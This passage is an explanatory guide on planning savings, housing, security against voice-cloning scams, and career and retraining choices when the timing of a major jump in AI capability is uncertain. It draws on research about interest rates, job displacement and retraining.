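| Recognised scientific result | Computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | No Clay prize for it before the end of 2028 | Perception, since capability has already leapt in mathematics | Judgement about the public | Regulator approves a treatment for a common disease that its developers credit mainly to AI |
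| General-purpose robots | No widely shared measure | "Nearly here" (Huang, January 2026) | Both | Judgement | Independent reviewer sees a robot do housework in an unfamiliar home with no remote operator |

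## Planning when the date is unknown: savings, security and large commitments

Nobody can predict when the next jump will come precisely enough to plan a house purchase around it, but people still have to decide whether to buy. One way to decide without picking a date is to write down a few scenarios, give each a rough probability, and compare what each choice would be worth across all of them.

### A degree or a short course

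Suppose Priya is choosing between a two-year degree and a short course. The jump that matters to her is the one after which employers use AI for most of the work the degree would prepare her for. The table gives an invented value for each choice over ten years, in thousands of dollars, compared with doing neither.

| | Jump within two years | Jump in two to ten years | Jump later than that |
|---|---|---|---|
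| Degree | −60 | +40 | +120 |
| Short course | +10 | +30 | +40 |

If Priya gives the three scenarios probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, the degree is worth 0.25 × (−60) + 0.45 × 40 + 0.30 × 120 = 39 on average, and the course is worth 28. If she changes the probabilities to 40%, 40% and 20%, the degree falls to 16 and the course to 24, so the course becomes the better choice.

The useful number for Priya is the probability of a jump at which her decision changes. If the middle scenario has a 40% chance, the degree is the better choice as long as the chance of a jump within two years is below about 35%. She doesn't need to know whether that chance is 10% or 20%, because she would enrol either way. She can't copy her probabilities from published AGI forecasts, which are about different events.

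The worst case matters as well as the average. The course makes money in all three scenarios, while the degree could leave her $60,000 worse off. If she would have to borrow that money and couldn't repay it, she should probably take the course even when the degree has the higher average. A choice that does reasonably well in every scenario also depends less on the probabilities, which are guesses.

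### Paying to keep a choice reversible

Option value is the value of being able to change plans later. Suppose a second university offers the same degree for $5,000 more, but students can leave after a year with a certificate that employers recognise. Leaving early cuts the loss in the first scenario from 60 to 25, including the extra fee. With Priya's original probabilities, this degree is worth 44 on average, compared with 39 for the ordinary one. With the more pessimistic probabilities, it is worth 27, which is also more than the course is worth.

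But the exit helps only if she uses it at the right time. If she has only a 50% chance of recognising an early jump in time, the flexible degree is worth 39, no better than the ordinary one. A 10% chance of leaving needlessly in each of the other two scenarios would lower her average outcome by about 7, which is more than she gained from the exit.

### Signals instead of headlines

Priya can reduce both mistakes by choosing a signal in advance, such as OpenAI reporting 80% success on tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing this within a year if the jump is less than two years away, a one in three chance if it is two to ten years away, and a 25% chance if it is later. She multiplies each figure by the probability of its scenario:

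| | Within two years | Two to ten years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Chance of the signal | 60% | 33% | 25% |
| Product | 15% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Probability if the signal appears | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Probability if it doesn't | 16% | 48% | 36% |

Dividing each product by their total, 37.5%, gives the probabilities if the signal appears, and these favour the course. If the signal doesn't appear, the degree's lead grows to 53 against 30, so a year without the signal is informative too. Startling demonstrations on the evening news would be about equally common in all three scenarios, so seeing one shouldn't change her probabilities.

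She could also postpone the decision for a year. She would then have a 37.5% chance of taking the course, worth $24,000, and a 62.5% chance of taking the degree, worth $53,000, for an average of about $42,000. That is only $3,000 better than enrolling in the degree now, and starting a year late would probably cost her more than that. It makes more sense to enrol now and use the signal to decide whether to stay for the second year.

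A personal plan needs only a few such rules, each with a source to check, a date for checking it and an action. For example, someone might decide to check the published job-cut figures every three months and, if employers blame AI for more than half of the cuts, increase their emergency fund from three months of expenses to six. Waiting for two signals from different sources is sensible before a step that is hard to undo, such as selling a house. There is no need to follow every AI release between checks.

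### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors face the same uncertainty with far more money at stake, so long-term interest rates might contain a forecast of their own. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If people expected it to make them rich, they would have less reason to save. They would also have less reason to save if they expected it to kill them. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. With the risk of death as a separate term, the rule is

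r = ρ + δ + γg

- r is the real interest rate, the yearly rate after inflation.
- ρ is impatience, or how much less people value something merely because it comes a year later.
- δ is the yearly chance of death, which here means human extinction.
- g is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes.
- γ is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1%, δ is zero and γ is 1. If the economy grows 2% a year, the real interest rate is 1% + 0% + 1 × 2%, or 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be about 8%.

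Those examples assume people know what is coming. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues allowed for uncertainty. They calculated that a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points to the American 30-year real interest rate, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13. The actual rate was 1.6%, so they concluded that either such AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong.

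Real rates have risen since then. The real rate on 30-year TIPS (US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation) reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the United States reintroduced the 30-year bonds in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three percent real TIPS yields boring but valuable* (2026). The ten-year rate rose from 1.843% in November 2025 (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025) to 2.438% on 23 July 2026 (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026).

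This rise is not clear evidence that investors have begun to expect transformative AI. In the model from the forum post, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points to the 30-year rate and a 45% chance adds about three, so a rise of 1.45 points would correspond to a chance of roughly 25%. But the same model predicts a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, so a level of 3.05% would imply only a small chance. Many other things also move interest rates. Chow and his colleagues attributed a two-point rise during 2022 mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

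Even so, the rate is far below what the model predicts for a jump within five years. Markets may be slow to correct a mistaken price, because an investor who bets on higher rates can lose money for years before being proved right. Or investors may rightly doubt that AI will speed up growth so much. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects will take decades, the current rate needs no correction.

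The rule may also be wrong for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, if AI brings new products that people badly want, they may still value extra money highly after they get richer, and so keep saving. It also matters how the gains are distributed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

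Some evidence suggests that good news about AI lowers interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the simple rule, lower yields would mean that investors expected slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which would be an odd response to faster progress. Yields may instead have fallen because investors expect the gains to go to wealthy people who save most of them, or because they think growth will make government debt safer.

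Thirty dates is a small sample, and the result is no longer statistically significant if certain pairs or trios are left out. But if a jump in AI capability can push interest rates either up or down, a household can't use rates to predict when one will come, and low rates don't rule one out.

### Saving more, saving less or carrying on

The case for saving more is that AI could move income from workers to owners. Someone who lost their salary but owned shares would still receive part of what the economy produces. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca models households whose share of AI's labour depends on how wealthy they are when automation arrives. Their competition to build wealth before then pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Real rates are far below that, so few investors seem to be competing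 this way.

The case for saving less is that money may be less useful later. An extra dollar would matter little if AI had made everyone rich, and nobody would spend it after a catastrophe. Chow and his colleagues therefore argue that people who expect transformative AI sooner than market prices imply should save less, or even borrow.

How much the risk of human extinction reduces the value of saving depends on its probability. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If it is 10% in each of the next three decades, someone saving for 30 years has a 73% chance (0.9³) of being alive to spend the money. At a real return of 3.05%, $1,000 grows to about $2,460 in today's money, so the expected value is about $1,800. Saving still looks worthwhile to someone who accepts his figure. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of survival would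 fall to 21% and the expected value to about $530, and spending more now would be reasonable.

The best argument for changing little is that savings matter most in the scenarios between abundance and extinction. Money put aside in 2027 will make little difference if AI brings either one, but a great deal if it eliminates some jobs, lowers some wages and leaves people to live into their eighties. People should therefore judge a savings plan mainly by the scenarios in which it affects their lives, even if they think others are more likely. For most people, this means continuing to save but keeping somewhat more of the money accessible. An exception is a pension to which the employer contributes. If the employer adds 50 cents for every dollar, the worker gains 50% at once, which is worth having on almost any forecast.

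Borrowing is riskier than saving less, because the loan must be repaid even if the forecast is wrong. Betting directly on interest rates is riskier still. For each percentage point that rates rise, a bond fund's price falls by roughly 1% per year of its duration, a measure of how far away its payments are. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would have lost about a quarter of its price as 30-year real rates rose from 1.6% to 3.05%. Someone who bet against the fund at the start of 2023 could have made money even if they were wrong about AI. The same rise in rates would have caused an unexpected loss for anyone who had bought the fund as a safe place for next year's rent.

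A person who buys an inflation-linked bond directly and holds it until it matures avoids that problem. At July's rate of 2.438%, $10,000 would grow in ten years to about $12,700 in today's money, assuming the interest was reinvested at the same rate. The gain is modest, but earning it doesn't depend on predicting AI progress.

### AI shares as insurance

Someone who fears losing work to AI could buy shares in companies that would profit from it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this as insurance. In its main example, a sudden advance increases the economy's output by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies become 3.2 times as large, while those from other companies grow by 20%.

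Suppose Priya earns $60,000 a year and owns $10,000 of AI shares. If such an advance cut her income by a quarter and the shares rose in line with their dividends, she would gain $22,000, about a year and a half of her lost income. That would help her through a career change but wouldn't replace her salary.

Buying AI shares as insurance also means accepting a lower dividend. In Chen's model, when the yearly chance of the advance is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. AI shares therefore pay 3.8% a year instead of 7.5%, so the insurance costs nearly 4% of the investment in each year without the advance. If real AI shares are already expensive because investors want this insurance, new buyers are paying the full premium.

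Ordinary investors can't buy a complete hedge, because some of the companies that gain most may be private or may not exist yet. Chen's model depends on this. A government might also tax the gains to support people who had lost their income. No portfolio insures against extinction. An employee of an AI company who buys its shares has no insurance against the company failing, because they would lose their job and those savings together. Progress in AI also may not raise the price of the shares that are supposed to benefit. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction to model releases in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

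Chen's paper is more useful for understanding the idea than for deciding how many shares to buy. AI agents generated most of it, and Chen warns in the preface that one proposition is incorrect as written, though it concerns public support for AI development rather than share prices. Anyone with a broad index fund already owns a good deal of AI stock, which is probably enough for most households.

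### An emergency fund, a home and debts

An emergency fund is useful whether someone loses income to AI, a recession or an illness, and it lasts longer if their fixed costs are low. Suppose a couple have $18,000 in savings and must spend $4,000 a month. One of them loses a job, and the other brings home $1,500 a month. They are short by $2,500 a month, so the fund lasts about seven months. If they had to spend only $3,000 a month, they would be short by $1,500 and the fund would last a year. Cutting their costs by a quarter would give them two-thirds more time to find work or retrain.

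Paying off a credit card at 20% interest is similarly safe, because it saves 20% a year regardless of how AI develops. Paying off a loan with a low fixed rate is less urgent, since its payments stay the same if interest rates rise. On a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage, a rise of two percentage points adds about $6,000 a year. If AI can push rates either way, a household without much spare income has good reason to pay slightly more for a fixed rate.

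Whether buying a home makes financial sense depends on how long the owners stay as well as on prices. Suppose buying and later selling a $300,000 home costs $24,000 in fees and taxes, owning it saves $4,000 a year compared with renting, and its price doesn't change. Owners who have to move after two years lose $16,000, and those who stay for ten years gain $16,000. Buying is then worthwhile if they are more likely to stay for ten years than to leave after two. A couple with jobs in different industries might be confident of that. A programmer in a town with one large employer should be less confident, and it would be reasonable for them to rent for another year or two so that they can leave more easily.

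A home also remains useful whatever happens to its owner's salary, because the owner will still need somewhere to live. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a reason to avoid a mortgage that is affordable only if both salaries last for 25 years, but it doesn't mean everyone should rent.

### Cloned voices and stolen accounts

Some personal security risks are already here. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warns that a scammer can clone someone's voice from a short clip posted online, then phone a relative, pretend to be that person after a car crash or in jail, and beg for money. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) reports that victims lost over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025. Trend Micro sells security software and so has an interest in playing up the threat, but $5 million is a small total for a crime that gets so much attention. Many victims presumably never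 report it, and the precautions cost almost nothing.

Since 2023, the FTC has advised people who get a panicked call from a relative to hang up and call the relative back (MPR News, *That panicky call from a relative?*, 2023). This works however good the voice clone is, because it checks the phone number instead of the voice. The number must be one the person already has, not one the caller provides. If the relative doesn't answer, another family member may know where they are. Families can also agree on a word that a caller must give before anyone sends money, but calling back is the better habit because a frightened person may forget to ask for the word.

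The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists other warning signs, including a demand for secrecy, insistence that only the person on the phone can help, and a fake lawyer or police officer who joins the call. These signs are more reliable than a robotic voice because fake voices will improve, but scammers will always need to stop the victim from checking.

Email is the most important account to protect, because anyone who controls it can usually reset the passwords to the others. A password manager makes it easy to use a different password for every site, so a thief who steals one can't use it elsewhere. A passkey, which lets people log in with their phone or computer instead of a password, also protects against fake login pages. Where a site doesn't offer passkeys, a code from an app is safer than one sent by text message. AI is getting better at finding flaws in software, which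 is a reason to install updates promptly. It also helps to keep a backup on a disconnected drive, and to have some cash and a few days' supply of essential medicines in case an attack shuts banks or pharmacies for a day or two.

### The cost of acting too early

Someone who acts too early on a correct forecast can lose years of income, as the example of the telephone operators shows. An operator in Lowell who saw the machines arrive in Lawrence in 1924 could have correctly concluded that they would one day take her job. If she had resigned at once, she would have given up a job that lasted until 1939.

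Some early mistakes are easy to repair. Suppose a 30-year-old expects AI to make money irrelevant and stops saving $5,000 a year for five years. At a real return of 3%, she will have about $66,000 less at 65, in today's money. If she notices her mistake at 35, she can make up the difference by saving about $1,350 more each year until 65. That is unpleasant but affordable for many people. Withdrawing a whole pension is much worse, because the tax and penalties are due at once and the rules may not let her put the money back.

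Leaving a degree, selling a home or moving away from family can be hard to reverse, and a month of frightening news can make these steps tempting. Acting early on a forecast can also do harm that isn't financial. A couple who postpone having children until they know what AI will do may wait too long, even if the forecast that worried them is later revised.

Waiting has risks too. It is hard to build an emergency fund after losing a job, and a family can't agree on a code word in the middle of a scam call. So it makes sense to take small, reversible precautions now, even against an unlikely jump, and to require much better evidence before doing anything that would be ruinous if the jump came ten years later than expected.

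## Choosing work, study and training

Most people have only one job, so they can't spread their risk the way a saver can by investing in hundreds of companies, and training for another job can take years. How badly a jump in AI could hurt them depends on how much of their job AI could do and how easily they could find different work, but most lists of threatened jobs consider only the first.

### Exposure and the capacity to adapt

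A job's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks for which AI has relevant abilities. High exposure can lead to layoffs, higher output or just a different working day, so it doesn't necessarily mean the job will disappear. Adaptive capacity is a worker's ability to lose a job and find new work without lasting harm. A designer with savings and a clerk without any may have equally exposed jobs, but the clerk is at much greater risk of lasting harm if laid off.

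*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates both for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the US workforce. For exposure, it uses earlier ratings of which tasks a language model could help people do in half the time. A task counts fully if the model is enough by itself, and half if it would need extra software. For a job with ten tasks, exposure is 60% if the model could speed up four by itself and another four with extra software.

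Their measure of adaptive capacity gives equal weight to four things:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth minus unsecured debts, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local jobs:** how many jobs there are per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work.
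- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Each occupation then gets a score from 0 to 100. A score of 14 means that the occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 14% of US workers.

| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
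| Interpreters and translators | 53,000 | 82% | 29 |
| Information security analysts | 179,000 | 54% | 97 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60% | 100 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 111,000 | 68% | 100 |

The most exposed quarter of the workforce contains 37.1 million people, and 26.5 million of them are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers in the study, are in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. That number would be about 9.3 million if exposure and capacity were unrelated, so highly exposed workers are generally better able to adapt than others. About five million of the 6.1 million are secretaries, medical secretaries and general office clerks.

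The high scores in the table are less reassuring than they look because the measure of transferable skills favours growing occupations but ignores whether AI could do those jobs too. A web designer's skills may transfer well to marketing, which is almost as exposed to AI. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that very powerful AI could make the same skills redundant in many occupations at once, and the people with the most transferable skills might then have fewer options than their scores indicate.

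The scores are also averages, so a secretary with a year's savings is in a better position than most secretaries. But no single factor gives complete protection. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had earnings losses only 1–4% smaller after losing a job. In another, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but didn't noticeably raise their next wage, which suggests that savings mainly help cover living costs during the search.

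### What losing a job costs

Many people who lose a long-held job find another but never catch up with their old earnings. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) estimated that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings in the long term.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used quarterly earnings records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to compare workers who left firms during mass layoffs with similar workers who kept their jobs, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (1992). Six years later, the workers who left were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, with little sign of further recovery. The sample excluded anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so it misses some of those who did worst.

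The losses were larger for people who had to change sector. Former manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18–20% less than expected, while those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. Some may have left because nobody in manufacturing would hire them, so the change of sector may not have caused the whole difference.

Losing a job reduces later earnings much more when the job market is weak. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who had spent at least three years with their employer. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff when unemployment was below 6% lost, on average, 1.4 years of their old earnings over the next 20 years, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8%. Both figures discount later losses by 5% a year.

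| Group | Loss in an expansion | Loss in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 21–30 | 1.7 years' earnings | 4.0 years' earnings |
| Men aged 31–40 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Men aged 41–50 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Men aged 51–60 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Women aged 21–50 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The figure for young men in recessions is so high partly because they were earning little when they lost their jobs. The oldest men's losses cover only ten years but amount to 24% of what those men would otherwise have earned, compared with about 10% over 20 years for the youngest.

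The estimated losses fall by about a quarter if the comparison group includes people who quit or lost their jobs outside mass layoffs. The estimates also come from ordinary recessions, after which most occupations recovered. If AI permanently reduced the demand for clerical work, a clerk's losses could be larger.

### Moving before a wave of layoffs

These results suggest that it's better to change jobs while employers are still hiring than after thousands of people with the same skills have started looking. For someone earning $60,000, the expected loss from losing a job is $84,000 in a healthy market and $168,000 in a weak one.

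However, the studies compare people who lost their jobs at different times, not people who left early with similar people who waited. The nearest evidence comes from a second group in Jacobson and colleagues' study, who left firms that weren't making mass layoffs. Their earnings fell by about half as much at first and recovered within three to five years. But many of them probably quit because they had found something better, so a worried clerk who resigns can't assume she'll do as well.

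Moving early has costs too. Suppose a worker on $60,000 can move to a less exposed job, but the lower pay and disruption would cost her $25,000 in total. If losing her current job in a wave of layoffs would cost her $168,000, the move is worthwhile only when it cuts her chance of that loss by more than 15 percentage points. In a healthy job market, where losing her job would cost $84,000, the move would have to cut the chance by 30 points.

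Newer employees are also more vulnerable. Davis and von Wachter found that men with three to five years at a firm lost their jobs in mass layoffs considerably more often than men with six or more. A move to less exposed work in another department of the same company is attractive because the employee may keep her seniority and her knowledge of the firm.

People who wait for a redundancy letter before looking for another job often start too late. In Pennsylvania, the earnings of workers who left their firms began to fall behind about three years before they left, compared with both colleagues at the same firm and workers elsewhere. A cut in hours or a temporary layoff is therefore a more personal warning than a headline about AI. It is a good reason to start applying for jobs, but not to resign before getting one.

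### Does retraining work?

Government retraining in the United States has a disappointing record. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reviews the main evaluations. Jacobs reports that a randomised trial of one national programme between 1987 and 1992 found no statistically significant improvement in earnings or employment, though the trial's own evaluators found modest gains for adults. In a trial of its successor, personal job counselling helped, but training showed no benefit within 30 months. People in a third programme, for workers hurt by foreign trade, still earned slightly less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs.

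Training for jobs in a particular industry has much better results. Jacobs calls the evidence on these "sectoral" programmes overwhelmingly positive but doubts whether they would work as well on a large scale. A course can help one applicant get a good job without increasing the number of good jobs.

The evidence most relevant to AI is more encouraging. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people in about 108,000 periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who had received only help with their job search. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Those who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, 29% less than exposed workers who trained for more general work.

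In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of the rise to people moving into less exposed occupations.

These figures probably overstate how much training would help a typical worker after a jump. Caseworkers decided who could train, and they may have picked more determined people. The figures cover only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before the programme and the three after it, so they leave out anyone who trained and then found no work. The gains were also largest when employers were short of staff. According to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025), exposed trainees had most often been customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, so the results provide little evidence about lawyers or programmers.

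*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It analyses over 23 million records from the same federal system and finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field. Their wages rose, but people often join such programmes just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low and likely to recover anyway. Hyman and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing trainees with other job seekers.

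The two studies are compatible if changing to less exposed work pays well but few people manage it. They also define exposure differently: the pessimistic study by how routine a job is, and Hyman and colleagues by what AI could do. Before enrolling, a worker should ask the provider how many of last year's students got jobs in the new occupation and which employers hired them. Enrolling is risky if the provider can't answer.

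### Career advice and the evidence for it

Nobody has tested the main published career advice about AI by tracking what happened to people who took it, but some of it can be checked against research on AI exposure, job loss and retraining.

In *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argues that skills will gain value if they are hard for AI to replace, help people put AI to use, produce something the world wants much more of, and are hard for others to learn. The economic reasoning is sound. Suppose a planner spends 30 hours a week drafting plans and ten hours with clients. If AI takes over the drafting, each planner can serve four times as many clients. If demand for plans also quadruples, every planner keeps a job, but if it only doubles, half the jobs disappear.

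Deciding which skills meet Todd's conditions takes judgement. His advice to learn to use AI is consistent with the lower returns that Hyman and colleagues found for moving into AI-intensive occupations. In that study, "AI-intensive" occupations are those whose tasks AI could do, which include a lot of clerical work, and few of the trainees were learning to manage AI systems. 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives free advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, so it gains influence if readers take AI seriously.

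Spencer Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions. His April 2026 article, *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI*, recommends against entering careers that AI is already disrupting, such as graphic design and translation. He suggests asking what a field would look like if everyone in it used today's AI, then asking again assuming another 18 months of progress. Manning and Aguirre's figures for translators support his warning, although exposure to AI alone doesn't show that jobs will disappear. For designers, he cites only people he knows who have lost work to AI. He presents the article as personal opinion, and has little to gain from the career advice beyond an audience for his newsletter and podcast.

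*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the jobs most resistant to automation will depend on human relationships. It advises readers to get to know many people and earn their trust. That may be right, but the post offers no data, and dealing with people doesn't protect a job by itself. Customer service representatives and cashiers deal with people all day, as telephone operators did. The customer has to want that particular person, as a patient may want a familiar nurse.

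The post also recommends spending more now and saving less for the distant future, because its author puts the chance of AGI before 2037 at over 80%. Someone who followed this advice too eagerly would use up the savings they need after losing a job, though the author endorses an emergency fund in the comments. The author has spent years researching the path to superhuman AI. The post is adapted from the author's personal newsletter, so readers it persuades may well subscribe.

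In a February 2026 essay, Matt Shumer, who sells AI products and so benefits from more people using them, told readers to spend an hour a day experimenting with the best paid models. That adds up to 250 hours in a working year, or more than six full-time weeks. There is good evidence that trying new models gives people a more accurate picture of what AI can do, but no evidence that an hour a day protects a job. The developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed, so people who practice may still misjudge how much AI helps them. Timing a few real tasks with and without AI every three months would be more useful.

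### Are people already changing their plans?

In a Harvard poll of Americans aged 18 to 29 in late 2025, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Some students may already be choosing different degrees. In a survey by the Computing Research Association that autumn, 62% of computing departments reported a fall in undergraduate enrolment. The survey can't show that AI was the reason, since new programmers had been struggling to find jobs for several years and students may have been reacting to that instead.

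Advice to avoid a subject can become wrong if too many people follow it. Fewer computing students in 2025 will mean fewer graduates in 2029, and those who stayed could face less competition if employers still want computing graduates.

The clearest change among workers is in their use of AI. A survey that Manning and Aguirre cite found that the share using language models rose from 30% in December 2024 to 38% a year later. That doesn't show how many have retrained or changed jobs because of AI. Gallup's figures on fear of obsolescence don't show this either, because people can worry for years without acting.

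### A student choosing a degree

A student benefits from skills that several kinds of employer want, whether the jump comes in two years or fifteen. Research finds that narrow training pays more for people who stay in the occupation, while general training makes it easier to leave.

Suppose a narrow four-year degree pays $5,000 a year more than a broad one until a jump in AI capability takes over the occupation. Its graduates then lose $45,000 while they find other work. If the jump comes in two years, a student starting the narrow degree now ends up $45,000 worse off than with the broad one. If it comes in fifteen, she gets 11 years of higher pay, worth $55,000, and ends up $10,000 ahead. The figures are invented, but they show why she might choose the broad degree despite its slightly lower pay when she can't predict when the jump will come.

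Work experience during the degree is also useful at either date, because employers already seem to be hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. Knowing a subject well enough to notice an AI system's mistakes is useful at either date too. Student debt should be small enough to repay on an ordinary salary.

The date of a jump matters most for people in long professional training, and a later jump can be worse for them. An American who starts university in 2027 and wants to become a doctor will finish training in about 2038 at the earliest. If a jump in 2029 makes medicine unattractive, she can change course after two years, but if it happens in 2042, she will have paid for all her training and practised for only a few years. Medicine is still less risky than this example suggests, because hospitals and regulators adopt AI slowly and much of the work is physical.

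### A mid-career office worker

At either date, a 42-year-old who has been an office administrator for 12 years, for example, should build up savings and keep in touch with former colleagues who might know of vacancies. She should also look for responsibilities that would be useful in another job, such as managing suppliers or training new staff. Job advertisements are a good free guide to which of her skills local employers want, and she can check them twice a year.

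If the jump is two years away, she should start retraining now, while she still has a salary. A $4,000 evening course would pay for itself within nine months of starting the new job if it raised her pay by $1,470 a quarter, the average gain in the first version of Hyman and colleagues' study. Quitting to study full time is much riskier, because she would lose a year or more of pay and might graduate just as other administrators start looking for work.

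If the jump is fifteen years away, that course could be out of date by the time she needs it, and a large pay cut would lower her income the whole time. Since she doesn't know the date, a short course that also helps in her present job is the best compromise. She should leave for a lower-paid job only if her own hours are falling or her employer has stopped replacing people who go.

She should also be choosy about her next job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study of displaced workers in which those who moved to more demanding jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding ones never did. The workers who got more demanding jobs may have been more able to begin with. Even so, using some savings to hold out for a better offer is worthwhile if she has a realistic chance of getting one.

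### Someone near retirement

A 61-year-old who plans to retire at 66 has less time than a younger worker to recover from losing a job. Workers aged 55 to 64 who lose their jobs are 16 percentage points less likely to find new ones than those aged 35 to 44, according to research that Manning and Aguirre cite. Keeping her present job is therefore usually worth more to her than preparing for another. Whenever the next jump in AI capability comes, she should work out the earliest age at which she could afford to stop working, and what she would live on if she stopped sooner than planned.

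She should be careful with offers of voluntary redundancy. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year and her employer offers a year's pay if she leaves now. If she refuses and her job lasts another 18 months, she earns $90,000 instead. Accepting makes sense only if she expects the job to end within a year or already has another job arranged. In the United States, leaving at 61 may also mean paying for her own health insurance until Medicare begins at 65.

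Long retraining seldom makes sense for her. If a course costs her $15,000 in fees and lost wages and raises her pay by $5,880 a year, she has to work for more than two and a half years to recover the cost. Learning to use the AI tools that her employer is introducing costs far less and could help her keep her job until she retires.

A jump in two years could cost her three years of salary, so she has good reason to save more while she is earning. A jump in fifteen years would come when she is 76, too late to affect her job, but it could still affect her investments.
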